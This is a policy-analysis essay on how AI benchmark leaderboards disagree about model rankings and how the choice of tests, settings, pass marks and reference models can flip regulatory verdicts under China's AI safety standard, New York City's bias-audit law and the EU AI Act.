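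Kendall's tau between Arena's order and Surge AI's is −0.21 for finance, 0.11 for healthcare, −0.57 for law and −0.25 for tax (using tau-b where two models tie). The four DAYJOB boards agree with one another better than any of them agrees with Arena, with taus between pairs of DAYJOB boards ranging from 0.18 to 0.62. These numbers are rough because they cover only eight models. Only the law result looks much like real opposition. A random shuffle would produce a tau of −0.57 or lower about 3% of the time, but the chance of getting at least one value that low across four boards is higher.

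Surge AI gives no intervals for DAYJOB, but a pessimistic guess is possible. Suppose each board has only 50 tasks, like the tax board, and repeated attempts at a task add no information. The standard error of the gap between Opus 5.5 and Argon on healthcare is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.483 \times 0.517}{50} + \frac{0.236 \times 0.764}{50}} \approx 0.093$$

or 9.3 points. The gap is 24.7 points, so its interval runs from about 6 to 43 and excludes zero. On Arena, Argon leads Opus 5.5 by 13 points, and their intervals don't overlap. That makes a clear reversal. If Fable 5.2's missing Arena interval is about ±10, like Carbon's, the same test finds seven reversed pairs:

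| Ahead on Arena | Ahead on DAYJOB | Boards |
|---|---|---|
| Argon | Opus 5.5 | Healthcare, law |
| Argon | Fable 5.2 | Healthcare, law, tax |
| Argon | Fable 5.1 | Law |
| Carbon | Opus 5.5 | Finance |
| Carbon | Fable 5.2 | Finance |
| Carbon | GPT-6 Astra | Law |
| Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Law |

Most of the other disagreements involve models that are tied or too close to tell apart. On Arena, Carbon and Argon are tied for first place, and the five models from Neon down to Fable 5.1 are nearly all tied with one another.

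Every clear reversal involves Carbon or Argon, two Google models that voters like but that do badly at these jobs. Without them, the taus between Arena and DAYJOB become 0.47, 0.55, −0.33 and 0.20, so these two models account for most of the conflict. Neon, a later model in the same family, does well on both sites.

The disagreement between Arena and DAYJOB seems to depend more on the type of job than on the scoring method. Arena uses votes and DAYJOB seems to use rubrics, but GDP.pdf also uses a rubric, and there Surge AI ranks Carbon first, with Muse Wonder, Argon and Neon in the top five. The same four models lead Arena. Long agent work doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, because Carbon also leads CoreCraft, Surge AI's test of agents in a simulated company.

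OpenAI's position changes the most. Its models hold the first four places on the law board and none of the first fifteen on Arena. A rule for "the fifteen leading models" would cover no OpenAI models if it used Arena's ranking.

### The composite indices

Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index in November, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and then Carbon. Arena's top fifteen also includes Fable 5.2, Neon and Carbon, but in reverse order. The tau is therefore −1, though three models in random order would produce that result one time in six. Neon's lead over Carbon on the index is small, so the only good candidate for a clear reversal is Carbon and Fable 5.2, which are 25 points apart on Arena.

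Artificial Analysis has estimated the index's 95% interval at less than ±1%, based on repeated runs of certain models. That covers the luck of a rerun but not the choice of tests, which changed a lot this autumn. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 for first place, six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both relations survived the next revision, version 4.3, in which Artificial Analysis gave the three models 53, 53 and 47. GPT-6 Astra now has 57 points under version 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, although the model is the same. (At its default effort setting it has 52.)

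These figures don't show that version 5 changed the order of the older models. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 lost first place, but the three models now on top all came out after version 5, so the new tests may not have caused the change.

Some entries on the index also combine two models. Claude Fable 5 refused certain prompts and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 stayed at or near the top when testers counted Opus 4.8's answers. When they counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately, Fable 5 dropped significantly. Artificial Analysis counts Opus 4.8's answers.

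With that rule, Fable 5 scored 50 on version 4.3, three points behind its successor, Fable 5.1. Expert judges preferred the older model on Antidote, another Surge AI board, where doctors, lawyers and engineers compare answers after checking the citations and running the code. Fable 5 has a rating of 1,099 (95% interval 1,085 to 1,112) and Fable 5.1 has 1,065 (1,048 to 1,083). If the errors are independent, the 34-point gap has a margin of about ±22, so this looks like a real reversal. Arena's voters show no clear preference between the two models.

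The Epoch Capabilities Index and Arena rank Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 in opposite orders, but the differences are small enough that the models are tied on both leaderboards. Epoch AI gives Opus 4.7 a score of 156.3, with an interval of 153.5 to 163.9, and Opus 4.6 a score of 155.6, with an interval of 152.3 to 163.1. Arena has Opus 4.6 ahead by 1,503 to 1,501, and its intervals also overlap almost completely.

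### Stanford's 2.7%

The best-known leaderboard comparison of 2026 was between American and Chinese models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reported in April that the performance gap between them had "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7%. Rogelberg (2026) repeated the figure in a *Fortune* article, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*.

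The 2.7% American lead is the 39-point gap between two Arena ratings exported in March, 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, divided by the lower rating. But that percentage depends on the 1,114 points that Arena assigned to Mixtral-8x7B. If Arena had given Mixtral zero points instead, the same votes would have produced ratings of 389 and 350, and the lead would have been 11.1%. Similarly, in its report, Stanford HAI gives the gap between closed and open-weight models as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, apparently because it divided the same 49 points by two different ratings.

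The 39 points do mean something when converted into an expected share of votes:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.556$$

Voters would prefer Opus 4.6 to Dola-Seed about 55.6% of the time, a modest lead that doesn't depend on Mixtral's rating. Stanford HAI was also right about the trend, because the gap in May 2023 was more than 300 points, equivalent to a win share of about 85% or more.

In the earlier copy of this autumn's board, Carbon had 1,526 points and the best Chinese model, from Moonshot, had 1,487, so the gap was 39 points, as it was in March. Stanford HAI's method, which expresses the lead as a percentage, would now give 2.6%, less than in March, only because both ratings are higher. The gap between first and sixth place also grows from 23 points to 28 when Arena leaves out ties.

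One model can be much better than another at hard problems and still have a win share of only 55.6%, because voters will split fairly evenly if most prompts are easy enough for both. Stanford HAI itself cites the audit by Singh and colleagues and warns that a model's standing on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

### CAISI's eight months

Two weeks after Stanford HAI's report came out, CAISI published the evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different Chinese models and use different units. Stanford HAI measured votes on everyday prompts, while CAISI measured success on difficult tasks and converted the results into a time lag.

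CAISI scored the models using one-parameter item response theory, on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28, about level with GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28. According to CAISI, however, the tests in DeepSeek's own report made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

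The results for Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro show where the difference comes from (the averages are simple means of CAISI's rounded scores):

| Test | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% |
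| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 94% | 96% |
| **Average of all nine** | **76.9%** | **72.1%** |
| **Average of the five science and maths tests** | **88.8%** | **90.6%** |

The Chinese model ranks first on science and maths alone, but the two models are probably tied. CAISI later published standard errors for V4 Pro, and if those for Opus 4.6 are similar, the interval for the 1.8-point gap is about −0.6 to 4.2. Both models also score near the maximum on most of these tests.

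The American lead depends on the first three tests in the table. Without them, V4 Pro is ahead by 87.8% to 87.2%, which is effectively another tie. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, and a simple average across those areas puts Opus 4.6 ahead by 70.7% to 63.1%. Science and maths together would need about 90% of the weight for V4 Pro to lead.

CAISI reports that it committed to its test suite in advance and didn't select tests by their results. That is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking afterwards, but CAISI is an office of the US government and might still have chosen a suite that suits American models. It developed two of the three decisive tests itself, including PortBench, which outsiders can't inspect. V4 Pro trails by 16 points on PortBench but by only five on SWE-bench Verified, which is public and whose answers might have leaked. But a harder test would produce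 the same pattern, and V4 Pro also trails by 14 points on CTF-Archive, which is public.

The harness might also have lowered V4 Pro's scores. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings, gave every model the same agent software and token budgets, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond to rule out configuration errors. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so this check can't reveal problems in the agent tests, which account for much of the gap. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'. It also estimated V4 Pro's CTF-Archive score from a subset of the samples.

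The eight-month estimate is much less certain than the ±28-point sampling error implies. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above V4 Pro. If that gap equals eight months of progress, the frontier rises by nearly 60 points a month, so the sampling error is about half a month either way. Using DeepSeek's tests instead of CAISI's changes the estimate by six months.

The boards still agree that Opus 4.6 ranks above V4 Pro. Opus 4.6 leads by 45 points on Arena, which corresponds to a win share of 56%, and Antidote's experts also prefer it. Its 199-point lead in CAISI's evaluation means that on a task Opus 4.6 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 24% of the time.

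Two American models in CAISI's table, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rank in the opposite order on Arena and Antidote. CAISI puts GPT-5.5 ahead by 261 points, far outside both intervals. On Arena, Opus 4.6 had 1,503 ± 3 and no OpenAI model had more than 1,485 ± 4. Antidote also puts Opus 4.6 ahead, by 1,042 (1,032 to 1,052) to 1,013 (1,000 to 1,025). CAISI ran GPT-5.5 at a higher effort setting than the version Arena added in April, which may explain part of the reversal. But Arena's public voters and Antidote's experts both favor Opus 4.6, so careless voting is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.5 is probably better at solving hard problems, and Opus 4.6 at writing answers that people find useful.

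### The GLM-5.2 assessment

In July, CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released the month before. It found the model's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of about six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months.

CAISI changed its tests after evaluating V4 Pro, so the results don't establish that China has gained two months since that model. The new suite had no abstract reasoning category, so it left out ARC-AGI-2, the test on which V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most. It also added ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser. On the eight tests with scores for both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 averages 76.8% and V4 Pro 75.3%. More than half of that difference comes from CTF-Archive, the test with the estimated score. On PortBench, V4 Pro leads 43.8%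 to 41.7%, with standard errors of about five points.

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. For maths, CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt, so the choice of prompt should not have put the model at a disadvantage.

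The American models had another advantage. CAISI tested the capabilities of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off, to reduce refusals. The lag is therefore measured against what American developers have built. The publicly available versions have those safeguards on, so members of the public who ask for help with hacking may get much less from them.

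## Fixed pass marks and how a change of test flips the verdict

A rule can require a model to score at least X on a test, regardless of how its rivals score. Companies then know their target in advance, and any number of them can reach it. But whether a model passes depends on its actual score, not just its rank, so switching to a judge that is stricter with every model by the same amount can change which models pass without changing the ranking.

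### China's 90% mark

The Chinese safety standard for generative AI services has pass marks of this kind. The English translation, CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* (2026), comes from a research centre at Georgetown University. It describes three tests of a model's answers:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to check, 1,000 for software | At least 90% in each check |
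| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% |

The last test stops a service from passing by refusing everything. Its questions cover subjects that a cautious chatbot might avoid, such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filters the service adds, which may be why the mark isn't higher.

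The standard puts its test methods in a reference appendix, which leaves the tester a lot of choice. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks, which concern "socialist core values" and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. That makes 1,130 questions, so the tester can put the other 870 wherever they like. Suppose a service gives acceptable answers to 85% of questions about the first 17 risks and 98% of questions about the rest. If all 870 go to the first group, its expected score is

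$$\frac{1{,}720 \times 0.85 + 280 \times 0.98}{2{,}000} = 86.8\%$$

and if they all go to the second group, it is

$$\frac{850 \times 0.85 + 1{,}150 \times 0.98}{2{,}000} = 92.5\%$$

The service fails with the first bank and passes with the second, and both banks meet the standard's minimums.

The result also depends partly on chance, because the test uses only a sample of questions. A service that would give acceptable answers to 89% of all such questions has about a one in six chance of reaching 90% on a sample of 1,000, and a service with a true rate of 91% has about a one in eight chance of falling short.

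The standard also doesn't set the wording of prompts, the randomness of the model's output or the number of attempts. It requires testers to write procedures for recognising each risk, but it doesn't name the software that does the checking. Requiring at least 90% in both human and software checks limits the effect of one lenient judge. However, the standard doesn't define a refusal, so two testers could disagree about whether an answer that gives half the information and a warning counts as one.

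Little is public about the results. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. The figure includes only completed filings, so it doesn't show how many services failed or by how much. The standard also took effect only in November 2025, so many of these services probably filed under earlier rules.

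According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, registering a large model involves several rounds of direct testing by the authorities. Euronews (2024), citing the *Financial Times*, described a company whose model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after some guesswork. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, a second-hand account of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes agencies that now coach companies for the test. If the coaching covers only the kinds of questions that testers usually ask, a pass is weaker evidence of how the model answers everyone else.

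A harder set of questions can make the same mark almost unreachable. Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations* reports that a Fudan University lab asked models difficult questions about socialist core values. ByteDance's model got the highest "safety compliance rate" at 66.4%, which is still far below 90%, and GPT-4 got 7.1%.

### New York City's bias audits

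New York City did the reverse and prescribed a formula without a pass mark. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that helps employers assess job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, tells auditors to compare groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For each group they calculate

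$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official guide, confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to a low ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply. People often use 0.8 as an informal pass mark. US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

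In one of DCWP's worked examples, a tool selects 52.2% of white men and 41.2% of Native American women, a ratio of 0.789. But only 17 Native American women applied, and the tool selected seven. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Because the group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor could also leave it out of the ratios, as long as the summary explains why and gives the group's numbers. All the other ratios in the example are above 0.8.

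For a tool that scores applicants, the formula replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, 15 men and five women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique from the auditing company Holistic AI, objected that the metrics the city had proposed for scoring tools could miss such differences and underestimate bias.

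Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. That seems to conflict with *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study of 13 audit reports, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. But the first figure counts audits and the second counts single ratios. If each ratio had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 30 independent ratios would have at least one low ratio 71% of the time:

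$$1 - 0.96^{30} \approx 0.71$$

A city that adopted 0.8 as a pass mark would have to decide whether every ratio must reach it. If so, audits that compare more groups would fail more often.

Missing data makes the results more doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest ratio each group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it. In DCWP's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84, but the race or sex of another 250 applicants was unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be as low as 0.51, if the tool had rejected them all, or as high as 1.27, if it had selected them all.

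Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share was 28%.

Auditors also interpreted the formula differently. In 54% of the audits, some ratio was above 1, which is impossible if groups are compared with the most selected group. Most of these auditors seem to have disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. When an employer lacks enough real data, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. Some audits used applicant scores from a random number generator.

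The stage of hiring that is audited can also change the result. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public job service in Barcelona, where women were 51.5% of those registered and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. But the ratio was 0.79 for shortlisting to mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for shortlisting to full-time jobs. The service would therefore pass at the 0.8 mark if the whole process were audited, but fail on either kind of shortlisting.

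The published audits may not be typical, since *Applied and Filtered* cites a finding that only 5% of 391 employers had posted one. Enforcement has also been weak. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city found one violation among 32 companies, while the New York State Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations that the city had missed. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

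### The same models under 48 settings

*AgentFairBench* (2026), which applies the impact ratio to AI agents, treats a pass as evidence only that the test did not flag one configuration of an agent. This caution makes sense because a language model's settings can affect its result as much as the choice of applicants affects a hiring tool's.

In the most direct test of this, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, ran three small open models through five benchmarks related to safety. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, compressed to run on an ordinary home computer. For each benchmark, the researchers kept the same questions (292 or 295 of them) and varied four settings:

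- the prompt, from a bare question to an instruction to reason step by step
- the randomness of the output (none, low or moderate)
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (zero, three or five)
- the scoring method

One scoring method extracts an answer from the text the model writes. The other disregards that text and selects the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The first method allows 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations of settings. The second works only without randomness, so it adds 12, for a total of 48. CrowS-Pairs supports only the second method and therefore has 12 combinations, while the other four benchmarks have 48 each. Across three models, this makes 612 combinations.

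For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the settings in which each model was ahead, then divided the smaller count by the total to get a flip rate. A rate of 0% means one model was never behind, and the maximum is 50%. The table gives the highest rate among the three pairs. The last column excludes the step-by-step prompt and the moderate randomness, which aren't standard settings for these benchmarks.

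| Benchmark | Subject | Orders of the three models, out of 6 | Highest flip rate | Without the unusual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 5 | 47.9% | 40.7% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 4 | 43.8% | 40.7% |
| ToxiGen | Implied hate speech | 5 | 35.4% | 44.4% |
| XSTest | Needless refusals | 6 | 29.2% | 33.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 3 | 25.0% | 0% |

Changing only the settings reversed the ranking of at least one pair of models on every benchmark. On XSTest, a tester could have put the three models in any order by choosing the settings. With the unusual settings excluded, five of the six orders were still possible on XSTest, but the reversals on CrowS-Pairs disappeared.

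Part of the instability comes from mixing two scoring methods that measure different things. When Li and colleagues used only the probability method on TruthfulQA, all 12 settings ranked the models in the same order. When they scored only written answers, the highest flip rate was still 36.1%.

The study counts any difference in scores, however small, so some of these reversals may be ties under the stricter standard of confidence intervals. But the range of scores was often much too wide for ties to explain all the reversals. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, for example, ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%.

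Even with these settings fixed, a model's score can depend on the test package. Li and colleagues ran an uncompressed version of Qwen through three standard packages, with no randomness and no worked examples. On TruthfulQA, it scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's package. With a pass mark of 50%, it would fail in the first and pass in the other two.

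No package was always the most lenient. On BBQ, the same model scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect. The packages present the answers differently. On TruthfulQA, for example, Inspect scores the letters A to D, while the other two score the full wording of the answers. Each package also drew its own 300 questions, but sampling error would normally explain only a few points of the gap on BBQ.

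### The compliance flip rate

Li and colleagues also measured how often a change of settings turns a pass into a fail. The compliance flip rate is the chance that a model passes for one tester and fails for another when the two pick different settings at random.

If p is the share of settings under which the model passes, then np settings pass and n(1 − p) fail. That makes n²p(1 − p) pairs with one of each, out of n(n − 1)/2 pairs in total, so the rate is

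$$\text{CFR} = \frac{2n}{n-1}\,p(1-p)$$

The 48 settings form 1,128 pairs, and a pair is mixed if the model passes under one setting and fails under the other. A model that passes under 24 settings has 24 × 24 = 576 mixed pairs, or 51%. One that passes under 36 has 36 × 12 = 432, or 38%. These rates match two of the study's results for TruthfulQA with a pass mark of 50%, which were 51.1% for Mistral and 38.3% for Qwen.

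Disagreement rates of 38% and 51% are both bad. If a model passes under 36 of 48 settings, a quarter of the possible tests would fail it, and two testers would disagree 38% of the time. The rate is also 38% for a model that passes under only 12 settings, so it doesn't show whether a model usually passes or usually fails.

The rate also doesn't measure how far scores move. If half of a model's scores were 49.9% and the other half 50.1%, it would have the maximum rate even though the settings hardly affected its scores. Mistral's actual scores on TruthfulQA ranged from 37.3% to 69.5%, so its verdict depended on large differences.

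Whether a change of settings flips the verdict can depend on the pass mark. With a mark of 50%, all three models passed ToxiGen and XSTest under every setting, so the flip rate was zero. With a mark of 70%, the flip rates on those two benchmarks were between 8% and 25%. On TruthfulQA, Mistral and Qwen scored below 70% under every setting. Yi had a flip rate of 22.3%, which together with its average score of 59% implies that it passed under six of the 48 settings. A company that could choose its own settings could make Yi pass by using any one of those six, so a rule would have to fix the settings in advance to prevent this.

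### Larger and more capable models

Compression doesn't seem to be the main cause of these results. When Li and colleagues repeated a small part of the experiment with uncompressed models, the typical score changed by 1.7 points, though one changed by 20.7. The three models kept the same order in 17 of 18 comparisons.

Model size may matter more. The researchers tested larger versions of Qwen and Yi under four of the settings, two for each scoring method. On XSTest, the gap between Qwen's best and worst scores shrank from 35 points to seven, and Yi's shrank from 14 to two. The gaps on ToxiGen also shrank. On TruthfulQA, however, Qwen's gap grew from 49 points to 63 and Yi's from 22 to 28, and on BBQ both models' gaps stayed above 40 points. Much of the remaining variation may come from the scoring method, since changing that alone had moved the smaller Qwen's TruthfulQA score by as much as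 47 points.

The study included no closed frontier models, and the evidence about those is more scattered. On the Artificial Analysis index, the effort setting alone would determine whether Claude Opus 5.5 reached a pass mark of 50. The formatting prompt in CAISI's maths tests made enough difference to lower a model's score from 95% to below 91%. But neither tester varied several settings at once, so these results can't provide a flip rate for frontier models.

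A frontier model may well pass an easy safety test under every reasonable setting, as the small models did on XSTest with a pass mark of 50%. The verdict would then be stable, but nearly every other model would pass too. If a regulator raised the mark to separate the models, it would be closer to their actual scores, where the choice of settings is most likely to change the verdict.

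## Rules that judge a model by comparison with other models

When a rule compares a model with other models, a rival's new release can change the model's legal status even if the model and its test results stay the same. Under a rule with a fixed pass mark, a new release doesn't affect which existing models pass. The EU uses comparisons both to add duties for the strongest models and to remove some duties from models that seem no riskier than an existing one.

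### High-impact capabilities in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. A model that has them counts as one "with systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

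The definition doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced. If only the best one does, the class may contain just one or two models. If the best ten do, a model only has to match the weakest of them, and the regulator needs a ranking to identify the ten. In November, Arena and Surge AI's law board would have produced very different top tens, especially for OpenAI's models. The European Commission's official Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), describes the test as covering "one of the most advanced models at that point in time", which fixes the date of the comparison but not the size of the group. It is also unclear whether a model "matches" the leaders if it trails them by less than the margin of error.

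The Act avoids these questions for many large models by using training computation. *Article 51*, in the AI Act Service Desk's official online text, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under *Recital 112*, the developer should notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of the model meeting the requirement or of learning that it will. Such a deadline suits computation better than test scores, because developers can't know those before training.

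Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers based on computation and revenue, and require steps such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. None of the three laws makes a company's duties depend on a test score.

Under Article 52(4), the European Commission can also designate a model below the computation threshold. Annex XIII lists what the Commission has to consider, including the model's size, training data, computation, types of input and output, benchmark results and number of users. One measure of reach is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The annex gives no weights, so the Commission would have to make an overall judgment.

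Article 51 also requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a type of follow-up legislation, to update the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when necessary. The Service Desk's text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the 10^25 threshold and names no benchmark. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect that day, left the article unchanged. The Act itself still doesn't specify how to measure whether one model matches another.

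### A score from four tests

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggested a method in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published their study but doesn't necessarily endorse it.

The regulator would start with a basket of tests that are general, widely accepted, public, unsaturated and cheap to run. As a guide to cost, running a test should take no more than $1,000 or three days of one person's work. The suggested basket has six tests:

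- MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge)
- GPQA Diamond (science)
- MATH level 5 (hard maths problems)
- HumanEval (short programming tasks)
- part of SWE-bench Verified (software problems)
- part of MLE-bench (machine-learning engineering)

The worked example uses only the first four, with results for 33 models as of February 2025.

The next step is to choose weights by principal component analysis, a way of summarising many columns of data in a few numbers. The regulator makes a table with one row per model and one column per test. Because some tests spread models out more than others, it first converts every score x to z = (x − m)/s, where m is the test's average and s measures how widely its scores vary. The analysis then looks for the weights v that make the weighted sum differ as much as possible between models:

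$$\max_v \; \text{Var}\left(\sum_i v_i z_i\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i v_i^2 = 1$$

The second condition stops the sum from growing just because all the weights grow. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, the result is close to a plain average. A test whose results were only weakly correlated with the others would get little weight. That makes sense for measuring general ability, but a hacking test could get a low weight for the same reason, even if the skill it measures is very dangerous.

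Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this first component as general capability. It accounted for 69% of the variation in their table, and the second component, which the method leaves out, for another 18%. After conversion back to ordinary scores between 0 and 1, the formula is

$$S = 2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27\,\text{GPQA} + 2.30\,\text{MATH} + 1.98\,\text{HumanEval} - 5.25$$

The weights look unequal mainly because the scores on some tests vary more. On the standardised scale, each test contributes between 23% and 26%.

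Finally, the regulator picks a reference model, and every model with at least that model's score has high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an illustration. It scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four tests, so

$$S = 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 - 5.25 = 0.98$$

or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Nine of the 33 models reach that threshold: o3-mini, o1-preview, o1-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o itself.

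To save money, the proposal also screens out weaker models in tiers. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro takes no further tests. The next tier requires 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH, and only the models that remain take the other tests. In the example, MMLU-Pro removes 19 models. If a model has to pass both tests in the next tier, three more drop out, leaving 11. The combined score then excludes Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro, leaving the same nine models as without the tiers.

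### Changing the basket, weights and reference model

Anyone can use the published scores to repeat the classification with other choices. In this table, rows that leave out a test use a plain average of the other three, and rows with a new reference model use the formula above.

| Choice | Models covered | Change from the original nine |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9 | None |
| 30% for maths, the rest shared equally | 10 | Mistral Large joins |
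| No MMLU-Pro | 11 | Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini join |
| No GPQA Diamond | 10 | Mistral Large joins |
| No MATH | 7 | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B leave |
| No HumanEval | 10 | Mistral Large joins |
| GPT-4o mini as reference | 11 | Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini join |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as reference | 6 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B leave |
| o1-preview as reference | 2 | Only o3-mini and o1-preview stay |

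The choice of reference model matters most, and no statistical method can determine which model to use. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the regulator as a matter of law, policy and risk. They add that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference than GPT-4o.

The basket matters mainly for models near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and GPT-4o scored 0.99, and four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond would have put Mistral Large over the threshold. With 198 questions, sampling error on that test is about ±7 percentage points for a single model, or ±0.23 on the combined score. The gap between the two models is therefore within sampling error, but they would have different duties under the rule.

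The exact weights matter less. Equal weights select the same nine models, which supports a simpler version that Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer, with a final score between 0 and 1. But raising the weight for maths from 25% to 30% would add Mistral Large.

Benchmark scores and training computation can also rank models in opposite orders. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, well above the Act's threshold of 10^25, but the model scores only 0.52. DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.83, but its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. A benchmark test could therefore catch efficiently trained models such as DeepSeek-V3 that the Act's computation-based presumption misses, though it would miss the Llama model.

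But a benchmark can also miss a strong model if the test goes wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came 31st of 33 because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering. Its 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have exempted it at the first screen. DeepSeek reported 84.0% on that test and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. With those two scores, R1 would pass the GPT-4o threshold even if it scored only 45% on each of the other tests.

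Hobbhahn and colleagues disclose this failure and call the table a proof of concept. The table probably has other faults, since it gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, the third-highest score on MATH, 73.3%, but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. The researchers also estimated a few missing scores. Errors like these can affect other models because every row helps set the averages and weights.

### The case for the proposal

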